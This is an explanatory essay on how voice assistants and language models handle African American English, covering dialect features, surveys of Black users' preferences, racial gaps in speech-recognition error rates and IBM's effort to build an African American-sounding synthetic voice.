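# Black voices in voice assistants and language models: how they are built and how authenticity can be tested

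## What African American English is and how machines produce speech

Voice assistants and chatbots can now speak in voices that sound Black, and they can write in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans speak. A company that wants such an assistant has to work out what would make it authentic and who could judge that. Speech researchers are not well organised to help. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) describe two research communities that examine the same systems but seldom cite each other. One builds the models and the scores used to evaluate them, while the other studies how people experience them. Authenticity is a problem for both communities, and understanding it starts with how African Americans talk.

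### A system of rules

Linguists have studied AAE since the 1960s, under names that include African American Vernacular English, African American Language and Ebonics. They have produced more research on it than on any other variety of American English, according to the linguist Tracey Weldon in *Middle-Class African American English*. AAE has rules of grammar and pronunciation, as does Mainstream American English, the variety that US schools teach and that most AI systems use by default. A speaker or a machine can therefore get AAE wrong by breaking its rules.

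Five dialect features show how the rules work. A dialect feature is a pattern of grammar, sound or vocabulary that distinguishes one variety of a language from others. The examples come from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of recorded and transcribed interviews. ORAAL, the University of Oregon project that hosts the corpus, also has an online guide, *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, that pairs each feature with a recording.

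Habitual "be" is the best known of the five, and outsiders often misunderstand it. An interviewee in Washington, DC, in the late 1960s said of other children that "they be bothering you while you try and do your work". The uninflected "be" means the bothering happens repeatedly. If it were happening at that moment, an AAE speaker would say "they bothering you" or "they are bothering you".

In her survey chapter *African American English*, the linguist Lisa Green uses two sentences to show how exact the meaning of "be" is in AAE. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical because it describes where the pools usually are across many churches. "That baptismal pool be behind the choir stands" is ungrammatical because a single pool stays in one place, so there are no separate occasions for "be" to describe. Software that had only learnt to replace "is" and "are" with "be" would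 produce both sentences.

Children who grow up with AAE know the difference between "be eating" and "is eating" by the age of five or six. A University of Massachusetts article describes an experiment by Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student. She showed children a picture of two Sesame Street characters, with Cookie Monster ill in bed without any cookies and Elmo nearby eating some. When she asked "Who be eating cookies?", white children tended to point to Elmo and Black children to Cookie Monster, who usually eats cookies. When she asked "Who is eating cookies?", the Black children picked Elmo. An assistant that said "your parcel be at the door" about one parcel that had just arrived would be misusing "be", which in this position describes something that happens regularly.

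The Washington interviewee also said "He nice", with no "is". Linguists call this copula deletion. The copula is the verb "to be" when it links a subject to a description. An imitator can easily miss the limits on dropping it. AAE speakers drop "is" and "are" but keep "am", "was" and "were", so "I coming over" is not AAE. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites a further condition that the linguist William Labov set out in 1969: the verb can disappear only where Mainstream American English allows a contraction. "He's nice" is possible, and so is "He nice". Nobody shortens "I know how nice he is" to "I know how nice he's", and AAE speakers do not drop the verb there either.

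Completive "done" marks an action as finished. "Bruce done left" means Bruce has already left, and a speaker in Princeville, North Carolina, talked of a spanking "for something he done did". White Southerners have a similar "done", but they stress it, while AAE speakers often leave it unstressed. A synthetic voice that stresses the word can therefore make the sentence sound more like white Southern speech.

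In multiple negation, several negative words express a single "no". Another Princeville speaker said, "I ain't never had no money no way". Many other vernacular varieties of English have multiple negation too, so the feature alone does not mark a speaker as Black.

Consonant-cluster reduction is a pronunciation pattern in which speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster, so "risk" becomes "ris'" and "accept" becomes "accep'". They can drop it when the vocal cords vibrate for both consonants or for neither, as in "nd" or "st", but "nt" at the end of a word stays whole. They are more likely to keep the last consonant before an ending that starts with a vowel, as in "acceptable". Most Americans drop such consonants when the next word begins with a consonant, but AAE speakers can also drop them when it begins with a vowel.

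Speakers use each of these features only some of the time. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), 37 of 100 short stretches of conversation from CORAAL contained none of five common grammatical features. An assistant that used one in every sentence would not talk like the people in the corpus.

AAE is distinct from slang. Jackson complained that critics confuse AAE with hip-hop talk, which in her view has about as much to do with AAE as surfer jargon has with standard English. Green traces the confusion partly to linguists, who in the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on adolescent boys, especially in inner cities, although people of all ages speak AAE.

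### The range of Black speech

That early choice of speakers also narrowed the idea of who counts as a speaker of African American English. Labov described the vernacular as the speech of Black youth, aged 8 to 19, who took full part in the street culture of the inner city. Weldon quotes the linguist Marcyliena Morgan's objection that this model leaves everyone else sounding "weak, lame, or white". She also cites Mary Bucholtz's defence that Labov's generation wanted to show sceptical teachers that the most despised speech had rules, and that the fluency of middle-class African Americans would not have made that case. The defence seems fair as history, but it doesn't help a company choosing a voice today, which would repeat the error if it chose the most marked speech it could find.

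Many linguists now treat AAE as a continuum. At one end, vernacular grammar, pronunciation, vocabulary and intonation occur together. Orlando Taylor used the term Standard Black English for speech further along the continuum that combines mostly mainstream grammar with Black idiom, rhetorical style and prosody (the pitch, rhythm, stress and timing of speech). Salikoko Mufwene, whom Weldon also quotes, observed that many African Americans avoid some vernacular features even at home, and that other African Americans would still recognise them as "talking Black". Using a definition this broad, Arthur Spears estimated in 1988 that about 85 per cent of African Americans speak some form of AAE. The figure depends heavily on the definition, and a continuum has no natural cutoff for deciding who counts as a speaker, a difficulty that ORAAL's *What is African American Language?* acknowledges.

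*Perception in Black and White* (Holliday, 2021) reviews research in which Americans could reliably identify speakers as Black even when the speakers used no non-standard grammar. It is much less clear which features of the speech they rely on, and nobody can yet tell an engineer exactly how to reproduce Black prosody. Holliday played 40 listeners phrases with two kinds of pitch accent, one simply high and the other rising from low to high. When she filtered out the sound above 400 hertz, which keeps the melody but blurs the vowels and consonants, listeners were more likely to judge a phrase with the rising accent to be Black. When she played the phrases unfiltered, they were less likely to.

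Green draws the continuum as a line on which a single speaker may also stand at different points at different times, depending on the surroundings. In a 1994 study, John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox found that an African American teenager, whom they called Foxy Boston, used more vernacular features with an African American interviewer than with a white one. Linguists use the term style-shifting for this change in speech according to the setting or listener, and most other people call it code-switching.

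AAE also varies with place, class, gender and age, and ORAAL gathers the main studies. Speakers on the eastern seaboard say "bof" for "both" more often than speakers further inland. In Detroit in the 1960s, Walt Wolfram found that the sharpest linguistic boundary lay between the middle and working classes. He also found that women spoke closer to mainstream norms than men, and adults closer than teenagers. Individuals do not always fit these averages. Community leaders in two North Carolina towns, for example, used more vernacular features than their status would predict. Communities also change over time. In Hyde County, on the North Carolina coast, older Black residents shared many local features with their white neighbours, while younger ones moved towards the AAE of the cities after the conflicts over school integration.

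A believable voice therefore sounds like someone of a particular age from a particular place. Speech software tends to lose these differences. Teleki and colleagues describe an "averaging effect", in which models trained on huge mixed collections of data reproduce the most common patterns and make individual voices less distinct.

Some African Americans do not speak AAE, and some people who are not African American do. Black British, Caribbean and African voices are different cases, so African American listeners' opinions of a synthetic voice are not evidence of what listeners in London, Port of Spain or Kano would think. Trinidadian English, for instance, has its own melody. *The Trini Sing-Song* compared its pitch with that of Indian and British English, and found that within Trinidad pitch varied with gender, age, ethnicity and whether the speaker lived in the countryside. Researchers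 have done far less work on how machines should render these voices than on African American ones, and many African languages lack the basic tools. XTTS-v2, a voice-cloning model (software that imitates a speaker from a recording), supports 17 languages, none of them African. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) trained its own voices for Hausa, Dholuo and Chichewa, all of them male because the source recordings were of men reading the Bible.

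### Words and sound

An assistant can represent Black speech in the words of its reply and in how those words sound. The two are most clearly separate in a chained system, which runs three programs in turn. A speech recogniser converts what the user says into text. A language model, which writes by predicting likely next words, composes an answer. Text-to-speech (TTS) software then turns the answer into audio, using pronunciation and prosody learnt from recordings.

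Habitual "be", the missing copula, "done" and multiple negation are visible in writing, so they depend on the language model. Consonant cluster reduction and prosody depend on the TTS voice. A company can change the language model or the voice without changing the other. Sentences with mainstream grammar in a voice built from Black speakers' recordings come close to Standard Black English, while vernacular grammar in a voice built from white newsreaders' recordings would match how few real people speak.

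Some features of AAE depend on both the text and how it is spoken. "They've BIN living in Chicago", with heavy stress on "BIN", means that they moved there long ago and still live there. In ordinary spelling the sentence looks like Mainstream American English, and only the stress carries the extra meaning. The language model in a chain would have to mark that stress in its text, and the TTS software would have to apply it. Phonetic respelling, such as "dat" for "that", is a cruder way to control pronunciation through text, and the resulting accent depends on how the TTS software converts the spelling to sound.

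A chain also loses information from the user's speech. *TASTE2* (2026) points out that only text passes between the parts, so the user's prosody, emotion and speaking rate cannot influence the language model. The text may also contain errors. Mojarad and Tang ran 10,036 CORAAL utterances through five speech recognisers and found that a missing copula raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while consonant cluster reduction mainly caused errors in the affected word. An assistant meant to adapt to a Black user may therefore have a poor record of how that user talked.

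Newer systems join the layers. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes a chained pipeline, a single voice model that handles speech directly, and GPT-Live, which holds a continuous spoken conversation while a separate system works in the background. When one model produces the audio, it can in principle produce stress and grammar together, but the developer can no longer replace the voice without changing the wording. Joining the layers does not ensure that a model responds to how a person speaks. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared models that take in speech directly with chained pipelines built on the same language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its pipeline, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. The models retained information about the manner of speaking but failed to use it, which the paper attributes more to training than to design.

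### Four meanings of "authentic"

Teleki and colleagues stress that accent and intonation always signal some group, so a voice assistant, unlike a text chatbot, cannot leave open who is supposed to be talking. People who call a Black voice authentic may mean any of four things, and a system can succeed at one and fail at another.

They may mean that members of the group recognise it. The judges are then African Americans, and the standard is the everyday one that Mufwene described. Teleki and colleagues separate avowed identity, how people describe themselves, from ascribed identity, which others attach to them. A company's assistant has only an ascribed identity, so the company's choice of listeners matters a great deal. Someone who knows AAE mainly from films may accept a caricature that a native speaker would reject.

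They may mean that it is statistically like real speech, with features appearing about as often, and in the same positions, as in recordings. CORAAL is the obvious corpus to compare it with. ORAAL describes it as the first public corpus of its kind, with more than 220 interviews and speakers born between 1888 and 2005. Its roughly 159.5 hours are divided into eight parts that range from Detroit in 1966 to Valdosta, Georgia, in 2019, so speech that matched the whole corpus would not match any particular community. People may also shift towards standard forms with a stranger or an interviewer who is not African American, so De Timmerman and colleagues used only the 48 interviews in which an African American interviewer knew the interviewee well. ORAAL releases the corpus free for research on non-commercial terms and offers additional licences for only four of the parts, so a company cannot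 simply download it and build a product.

Even if a system perfectly reproduced the way a teenager in Atlanta talks to her friends, that speech would be wrong for an assistant reading a 60-year-old's test results aloud. Foxy Boston changed her speech with her listener, and a designer has to decide who the assistant is supposed to be, whom it is addressing and on what occasion, which cannot be determined from feature rates in a corpus.

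The last meaning concerns whether Black people took part in making the voice and agreed to the use of their speech. Listening tests cannot show this. Teleki and colleagues argue that a community's presence in the training data does not mean that the system serves it, and they point to projects in which communities have more control, such as Te Hiku Media's speech recognition by and for Māori people. The Mozilla Data Collective has recently begun to let communities be paid for their data. Without an arrangement of this kind, critics can still call a voice digital blackface even if Black listeners recognise it and it matches CORAAL feature for feature. Critics use the term for the use of Black personas, voices or expressions online by people or companies that are not Black.

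## What Black users want from a voice assistant or chatbot

Whatever a company means by "authentic", it first has to decide whether its assistant should use AAE at all. Black users disagree about this, and many want different things from different kinds of software.

The clearest evidence comes from a survey of 104 Black Americans, published in 2025. Researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, then described seven kinds of AI tool and offered the same five answers for each. The tool could always use Mainstream American English, always use AAE, let the user switch between the two, or detect which one the user was using and adapt to it. Respondents could also say they had no preference as long as the tool worked. The table shows how many people chose each answer.

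| Tool | Always mainstream | Always AAE | User's switch | Automatic detection | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household assistant | 27 | 20 | 32 | 15 | 10 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 13 | 35 | 21 | 5 |
| Professional assistant | 35 | 7 | 39 | 14 | 9 |
| Educational avatar | 40 | 8 | 36 | 12 | 8 |
| Customer service chatbot | 43 | 12 | 22 | 16 | 11 |
| Text message autocomplete | 22 | 7 | 34 | 34 | 7 |
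| Email autocomplete | 72 | 5 | 21 | 3 | 3 |

Few respondents wanted AAE all the time. The household assistant had the most support for it, from 20 of the 104. But email was the only tool for which a majority chose permanent mainstream English. For five of the seven tools, more than half chose an answer that allowed AAE at least some of the time. The sample is too small to rank answers that are four or five people apart, so a switch did not clearly beat a mainstream default for the household, personal, professional or educational tools.

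Respondents' answers differed most between email and text messages, although autocomplete finishes the user's own sentence in both. The words go out under the user's name, so the user bears the consequences of a bad guess. An email may well go to an employer, and the researchers attribute the preference for mainstream English in formal settings to ideas of professionalism. Texts mostly go to people the sender knows. When asked where they preferred to use AAE themselves, respondents most often named social gatherings, family gatherings and circles of friends. A mainstream completion would sound stiff in those settings, and 34 people were happy for the software to detect their variety in texts, compared with three in email. At least 50 of the 72 who wanted only mainstream English in email wanted something else in texts, so a single setting for the whole phone would be wrong for about half of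 the respondents some of the time.

The respondents were mostly under 45, and 81 of them had at least some college education. They imagined using these tools rather than trying them. The researchers had other Black raters judge AAE written by language models, but those judgments don't show whether people want tools to use it. The five answer options covered only the choice between two varieties of English, so they left out a Black-sounding voice with mostly mainstream grammar. Someone who chose "always mainstream" might have liked such a voice.

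### Tools that miss and tools that imitate

People can react differently once they see what the software produces. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans who already used AI writing tools. Each participant then spent three minutes in Google Docs writing up a piece of gossip as if texting a best friend, and discussed the corrections the software suggested. Finally, the interviewer gave the story to ChatGPT and told it to add ten sentences in the same tone and vernacular.

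The most common complaint was that the tools did not recognise how participants wrote. Autocorrect changed the words they used with friends until the message made no sense. One woman, a portfolio manager, expected it to change "fleek" to "flake", and concluded that the software "wasn't built for us". The tools' handling of names annoyed people even more. One man said his word processor marked his middle name as a spelling mistake, and others had noticed that names they thought of as white rarely got the red underline. A graduate student said she hated the underline and that it made her self-conscious about words she knew were right.

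Participants also disliked ChatGPT's attempts to write like them. One gave it "A for effort" but said it did not sound like her. Another, a graduate student in informatics, compared its slang to 1970s films with Black characters and called the continuation "almost disrespectful". She felt the model was making assumptions about her. ChatGPT had made the opposite mistake with a man who once asked it for a dialogue between himself and someone else. It wrote "Hey, dude", and several corrections did not bring it any closer to the way he talks.

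Two of the 13, however, asked for machines to use more AAE. One thought this would make the tools more inclusive, and the other wanted them to imitate African American conversation more. Even the student who disliked the continuation thought an AI should perhaps reply in AAE, as long as it avoided stereotypes. She would be more comfortable if someone from her own community had created the system or advised on it.

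Her position is consistent if we treat understanding AAE and producing it as separate abilities. A spelling checker that accepts "fleek" and a person's middle name has to recognize those words but doesn't have to write AAE, and hardly anyone objects to that. Producing AAE is riskier because the machine then uses a way of speaking that belongs to particular people.

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) draws on research about women of colour at work that may help explain why a red line under a name and a bad imitation hurt differently. The women tended to feel shame and blame themselves when a slight was ambiguous, such as being overlooked by colleagues, and to feel angry when it was plainer, such as being treated as exotic. The red line resembles the ambiguous slight, and the bad imitation resembles the plainer one. This parallel is a guess, but it fits what the participants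 said about each failure.

Many of the same people valued the tools' mainstream English. They used the tools for work emails and first contact with business partners, and one hoped the tools would help applicants get a first chance. The portfolio manager said people use Grammarly, a writing assistant, to sound more intelligent and end up sounding "like a Caucasian person". She did not equate American with white herself, but she thought some people did.

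A sample of thirteen people is too small to show how common these views are. All but one were under 35, most had degrees, and the first author recruited them partly through his own social media accounts and group chats. They were also judging an older version of ChatGPT. A newer model may imitate better, though that might not satisfy the student who felt that the software was presuming to know her.

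### Being misheard

Unlike writing tools, which receive words as typed, voice assistants have to work out what a person said, and Black users have years of experience with them getting it wrong.

Researchers measure these mistakes with the word error rate, which is the number of words a speech recogniser replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "he be coming home late" and the recogniser writes "he became home late", it has replaced one word and dropped another, which makes two errors in five words, or 40 per cent. Mojarad and Tang cite earlier work that gives this confusion of "be comin'" with "became" as an example. The error also removes the habitual meaning and puts the verb in the past tense.

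In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on Black and white speakers. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. The gap was just as wide when both groups said identical phrases, so the main problem was how the systems handled the sound of Black speech. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies disclose, lists this gap among the incidents that the providers did not disclose either beforehand or afterwards.

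Those figures are now out of date, and later ones are hard to compare with them. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reported average error rates of 20 per cent for African American speakers and 15 per cent for white speakers on four commercial systems. Apple's and Google's systems were each ten percentage points worse for the African American speakers, Amazon's was two points worse, and IBM's did equally badly for both groups. The tests date from 2022 and involved only four speakers per group, who read single words inside a fixed phrase, so the results don't reflect any errors that AAE grammar might cause.

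Free conversation is harder to transcribe. Zolnoori and colleagues tested four systems on recordings of patients talking with nurses at home. One Amazon system had a median error rate of 50 per cent for Black patients and 33 per cent for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that all four systems, including OpenAI's widely used Whisper, did significantly worse for Black patients. The gaps were largest in language that carries emotion and social meaning, which a nurse would particularly want transcribed correctly.

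Newer and larger systems make fewer mistakes overall, but they have not reliably closed the gap. Mojarad and Tang found that larger or better-trained versions of the same models made fewer total errors, but the effect of a missing copula or a reduced consonant cluster did not consistently shrink. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, and the gap between mainstream and minority accents narrowed significantly on only two. Some new systems were far worse on a minority accent than their predecessors. Developers could easily have missed this, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports took any account of accent diversity. Most of the speakers in the recordings had learnt English as a second language, so the study provides little direct evidence about AAE, but it is a good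 reason not to assume that the newest recognisers have solved the problem.

Mengesha and colleagues (2021) found that recognition errors made African Americans feel "othered", and that they changed how they spoke to be understood. In a study by Harrington and colleagues (2022), Black older adults who asked a voice assistant for health information struggled to phrase their questions so the assistant could follow them, found the effort tiring in the way code-switching is, and felt inadequate when it failed. Cunningham and colleagues (2024) called this work of adjusting one's speech "invisible labor", because developers never see it and people with mainstream accents don't have to do it.

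*Machine Listening* (AIP Publishing, 2024) describes an experiment in which Cohn, Mengesha, Lahav and Heldreth measured the change. Nineteen Black adults who had had trouble with voice technology asked the same questions as if to a voice assistant, to someone they knew and to a stranger. They spoke more slowly and with a flatter pitch to the imagined assistant. Americans in general slow down for machines, and the experiment had no white comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the change comes from a history of errors. The flatter pitch still matters here because prosody is one of the cues Americans use to recognise a speaker as Black.

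In the largest and most recent of these studies of experience, Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 self-described speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States. Eighty-six were in Atlanta, where most participants were Black; the other sites included Creole, Caribbean and Native American speakers. Most of the 215 said that voice technology ignored their cultural background and required them to adjust constantly. They knew that the systems had not been designed with them in mind, and many blamed themselves anyway when the systems failed. They were still very willing to help improve the models, but Liang and Wassink cite work by Pospisil and colleagues in which about 76 per cent of the people who found the effort and worry excessive said they would never go back to voice assistants.

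These people wanted the assistant to understand them the first time. None of them complained that it didn't talk like them. A company that gives its assistant a Black voice without improving the recogniser would make things worse, because users would expect the assistant to understand AAE and would use it more, and the recogniser would still get it wrong.

### Default, detection or a switch

Better recognition should come first under any policy, and it does not settle which variety the assistant should answer in. The survey leaves three serious candidates, because so few people wanted AAE all the time. (Permanent AAE might still suit a product that people seek out for it. Latimer.AI, which has the nickname "the Black ChatGPT", is one of the few commercial language models aimed at Black and brown users, and anyone who opens it has already made a choice.)

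Defaulting to mainstream English is the easiest option to build. It was the most popular answer for email and customer service, it helps people who want to sound professional, and it cannot produce a caricature of AAE. Critics say it repeats the old message that AAE is bad English. One of the 13 writing-tool users asked "incorrect to who?", and another worried that children would think the machine's English was the only proper way to speak. The default may be popular because of this stigma, since people who expect an employer to mark them down for AAE will ask for mainstream emails.

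That last point is probably true, but it doesn't justify a company overriding the request, because the user is the one who would lose the job. As for the stigma, an assistant does the most harm when it treats the user's own words as mistakes, and it can stop doing that without changing how it replies. It can understand "he be working late", leave the sentence as it is and answer in mainstream English, much as many bilingual families hold conversations in two languages. This defence works less well for voice than for text, because every accent suggests some group, so a company that offers only a white-sounding voice has still chosen which group its product sounds like.

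Automatic detection is appealing because it resembles the code-switching that people do and doesn't require finding a menu. A third of the survey's respondents wanted it for text messages. But the software may stereotype the user. If a system detects a Black voice and starts dropping copulas, its response relies on an assumption about the person that may be wrong and is likely to offend. The problem may come from the language model as well as the detector. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025), which also reports an experiment on reliance and trust with 498 AAE speakers, warns that models that adapt to their users run a growing risk of appropriating dialects tied to minority experience.

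Some users may object when a chatbot replies in AAE, even if it ignores race and responds only to the grammar they have just used. ChatGPT did something very close to this in the writing study, where a participant wrote in her own vernacular, got the same vernacular back, and felt that the machine was making assumptions. Other users would welcome such a reply, but the software can't tell in advance which ones.

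Detection also has a practical weakness that a better language model would not fix. Black users often change how they talk when they address a machine, so the detector does not get their usual speech, and the recogniser may miss some of the AAE features that remain. Even among friends, AAE speakers use each feature only some of the time, which leaves little evidence to detect. A detector would tend to miss the people who code-switch best, and the assistant might change variety halfway through a conversation when the detector picked up the first habitual "be".

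The third candidate, a switch, lets people choose for themselves, and choose differently for email and for texts. It was the most popular answer, or tied for most popular, for the household, personal and professional assistants and for text messages, though mostly by narrow margins. But a switch only helps people who know it exists. If it is buried in the settings, everyone who never finds it gets the mainstream default, even though the company can say it offers a choice.

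The remedy is to offer the choice to everybody when they set up the assistant, and to let them change it later by asking aloud. Offering it only to people whom the software took to be Black would bring back the guess that the switch was meant to avoid. This again makes Black users do the extra work, but choosing once takes far less effort than rephrasing every request, and the choice could appear beside others that all users make, such as the voice and its speed.

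The labels for this choice need care. One participant in the writing study suggested a "writer's mode" and an "academic mode", but quickly withdrew the idea because calling mainstream English academic would still imply that AAE was not. Naming the varieties avoids this problem. When the survey asked what people called the variety, the most popular term was "African American English", followed by "African American Vernacular English" and then "slang", which would be a poor label. A voice assistant also needs separate controls for the voice and the wording. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that wrote AAE often did worse with AAE speakers than standard ones, while spoken chatbots did better with an African American voice and some AAE. A control that changed both together would make some users give up a voice they liked.

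On this evidence, a switch is the best of the three options. Mainstream English would be the default, and users could turn on automatic detection, most plausibly for texts. Email autocomplete should stay mainstream unless the user chooses otherwise. The support for a switch comes from one modest survey and the weaknesses of the alternatives, and a company with many Black customers could cheaply improve on it by asking them what they prefer.

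An optional AAE setting will not satisfy everyone. Some of the writing-tool users felt protective of AAE and thought it should stay within Black communities because wide use would dilute it. A setting that anyone can turn on lets people with no connection to the dialect use it, and the company could prevent that only by checking its users' race, which would be worse. A company that takes this view seriously can leave out the setting and spend the money on speech recognition.

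## Choosing, recording and building a Black synthetic voice

A company that offers a Black voice usually has to find someone to record it, and the choice of speaker determines much of how the assistant will sound. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) is an unusually full account of the process from IBM Research. It describes an attempt to build a voice for customer service and tutoring that reads standard English sentences and still sounds African American. The researchers were aiming for roughly what Orlando Taylor called Standard Black English.

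### Casting

The team held open auditions at a recording studio in New York. The audition call asked for a speaker of African American English, gave Black voices in the media and newscasting as examples, and did not specify age or gender. Sixteen men and three women came, and each had 15 minutes to read two short dialogues, a brief narration and eight separate sentences. The team itself narrowed the 19 candidates to 11 for technical and practical reasons.

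It then recruited 17 African American employees through a company Slack channel to choose among the 11. They took part without pay in three focus groups in September 2022. The first two groups, of seven and four people, each judged half of the candidates, and a third group of six re-ranked the favourites. In every group, participants first discussed their hopes and fears for the project. They then rated each candidate on six questions, talked about what they had been listening for, looked at their combined scores and agreed on an order. The third group ranked four strong candidates at the top and, after some debate, put a woman first.

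One participant said the main fear would have been that IBM never held the focus groups. Others doubted that a single voice could stand for so many people, and one asked the team what it wanted the voice to represent. The strongest worries were about stereotypes. "Give us representation, but don't give us too much representation," one person said. Several said the voice should avoid Ebonics, and one of them contrasted it with a voice that was "respectful and authentic".

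Some participants knew from experience that strangers on the phone assumed they were white. One joked about putting on a deep "James Earl Jones voice", after the actor, to sound African American. Another participant wanted to know whether the company would count how many people used the voice, and what would happen if few did.

The team drew five guidelines from these discussions:

- Involve African Americans in all parts of the process.
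- Address the difficulty of representing the diversity of African American voices.
- Avoid stereotypes and Ebonics.
- Deal with the difficulty that other people have in recognising African American voices.
- Make sure that people use and measure the voice correctly.

The team drew four selection criteria from participants' reasons for preferring one candidate to another: the voice should represent African Americans, speak clearly, convey empathy and suit its job. The last two could conflict, since some voices that would have been pleasant reading a book lacked the authority that one participant wanted in customer service.

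The rule against Ebonics is complicated by the word's two meanings. These participants used it for bad grammar and caricature, but linguists have used it as another name for AAE, the variety that the audition call had asked for. IBM resolved this by keeping the grammar standard and looking for AAE in the sound of the voice. That is a sensible brief for a customer service agent, and it fits the survey, in which mainstream English was the most popular choice for such chatbots. But it is weak evidence of what Black Americans in general would accept, because, as Pinhanez and colleagues acknowledge, their participants were well-educated, middle-class employees of one large company and hardly representative.

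The demand for clarity may also have worked against the project's aim. One participant listened for a voice that could "pronounce every syllable of every word". AAE speakers drop some final consonants by rule, so a panel that rewards full enunciation will tend to favour the actors who do this least. A consensus ranking adds to the effect, because a voice that divides the panel will lose to one that nobody minds. One member of the last group described the candidates as "safe".

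### Recording

Unscripted conversation sounds natural, but it is full of false starts and repetitions that TTS models reproduce badly. Actors who read isolated sentences avoid these problems but tend to sound less expressive. IBM's team compromised by writing conversations between a customer service agent and a customer. It put "oh", "aha", "um" and "uh" into the lines and tagged each line with its function in the conversation. The actor read the agent's lines aloud and the customer's lines silently, so that she had something to react to. She could depart slightly from the script, and the team later corrected the text to match what she had said.

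She knew from the start what IBM intended to do with the recordings. Sixteen hours in the studio produced about six hours of speech. The team used 5.5 hours to train the model and kept the rest to check it.

A director who corrects an actor's vowels or intonation will often move them towards the standard. To avoid this, the team explained the tags only in broad terms and left most of the pronunciation to her. When she asked about a rare word or a proper name, they suggested the dictionary pronunciation. This was a good precaution, but the recordings are still not a sample of how she talks at home, because she was playing a customer service agent for a technology company, a role in which many African Americans would shift towards the standard without being told to.

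### From text to sound

Suppose the finished system has to say "Oh, I can fix that last bill for you." A text-processing program first converts the spelling into speech sounds and marks the phrase types. It passes these on with the tags, which might identify the line as an offer of help and "oh" as an interjection. A neural network called an encoder combines the sounds, phrase types and tags into a numerical description of the sentence, and the system adds a label for the speaker.

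The prosody module then predicts the pitch, duration and energy of each word and of the utterance as a whole. Another component predicts how long each sound should last. A decoder uses these predictions to produce a spectrum, which sets the strength of each frequency band from moment to moment and so determines the vowels and consonants. A final program, the vocoder, turns the spectrum into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

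The qualities that make a voice sound Black can therefore get lost in several places. Intonation depends mostly on the prosody module, and vowels on the spectrum. Dropped consonants may also depend on the first program. If its pronunciation dictionary gives "last" a final "t", the rest of the system has to learn from the recordings when the actor weakens or drops that sound.

The model also has little data for anything the actor never recorded. Her script followed written standard English, so it would have had no stressed "BIN", and this voice would probably get the stress wrong even if a language model marked it. A company that wants its assistant to speak AAE grammar as well as sound Black would have to include that grammar in the recording script.

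### Her voice alone, or four others too

Five and a half hours is not much speech for a model of this kind. The IBM team trained one version on the actor's recordings alone and another on her recordings plus 60 hours of speech from three women and a man. All four spoke Mainstream American English, and none was African American. Their speech made up about 92 per cent of the second version's training audio.

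There was a reasonable case for adding other speakers' recordings. Speakers of American English have most of the patterns for turning text into sound in common, such as where to pause and how one consonant runs into the next, so a model can learn these from anyone. The speaker label is supposed to keep each person's characteristics separate. IBM had used the method successfully with other voices, and the vocoder in both versions was trained only on the Black actor's recordings. The larger version removed some faults of articulation and prosody the team had heard in the smaller one.

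The objection is that prosody also helps distinguish Black speech. If the model has too few examples of how this actor handles a particular kind of sentence, it may use the pattern that the other four share. Teleki and colleagues' "averaging effect" would then happen inside a single company's training set.

IBM's comparison cannot show whether this happened, because the team's speech experts judged the quality of both versions by informal listening, and no panel of Black listeners compared the two. The team then picked the multi-speaker model with the lowest validation loss, a measure of how far a model's predictions are from recordings it has not trained on. A model with a low loss can still make small, consistent errors in the features that matter here.

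A remark from a later session suggests that the synthetic voice did lose something. After hearing it and the actor's own recordings, an African American employee said the developers "took a little bit of her Black away", but added that enough remained to recognise a Black woman. Others in the session also had no trouble recognising her as one, although most of the general US listeners in IBM's larger tests thought the voice was white. But the employee was comparing a synthetic voice with a human one, and the model trained on the actor alone might have lost just as much. A blind test in which Black listeners heard the same sentences from both synthetic versions and chose the one closer to the actor would settle this at fairly low cost. IBM has already published samples of each.

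Recordings of other Black speakers would be a better source of the extra hours, but few are suitable. TTS models need clean studio speech, and some of CORAAL's interviews are more than 50 years old. The interviews are also free only for non-commercial use.

### Black voices in commercial products

IBM was not the first company to try this. In 2020, the speech company Acapela announced that it would make "the first African American English Text-to-Speech Voices", but AT&T had already made one. An obituary of the speech scientist Ann Syrdal in Acoustics Today (2020) lists an African American voice among the results of the project that became AT&T Natural Voices, a commercial product.

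Acapela's voices were for people who cannot speak and instead type or select words for a device to say aloud. AssistiveWare, which makes apps for this purpose, started a Facebook group for speech-language pathologists in the summer of 2020 to work out what makes a voice African American. Edwards, who took part, writes in *Diversity in AAC* (2021) that the discussion went beyond vocabulary and grammar to intonation, rate and timbre, which are hard to measure. IBM, by contrast, consulted African American listeners with no professional interest in speech.

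The first voice, a woman named Tamira, became available in products from the device maker PRC-Saltillo in September 2021, according to its *Introducing* (2021). By October 2022, Darius, Malik and Tiana had joined her, and AssistiveWare offered all four voices in its apps as a man, a woman, a boy and a girl. Kurzweil Education later added the two adult voices to a reading program, saying that they sounded more like some of its users and their communities (*Kurzweil 3000 August Feature Updates*). AssistiveWare calls these AAE voices, but the name describes only their sound. The person using the device chooses the words, so Acapela doesn't have to decide how much AAE grammar to include.

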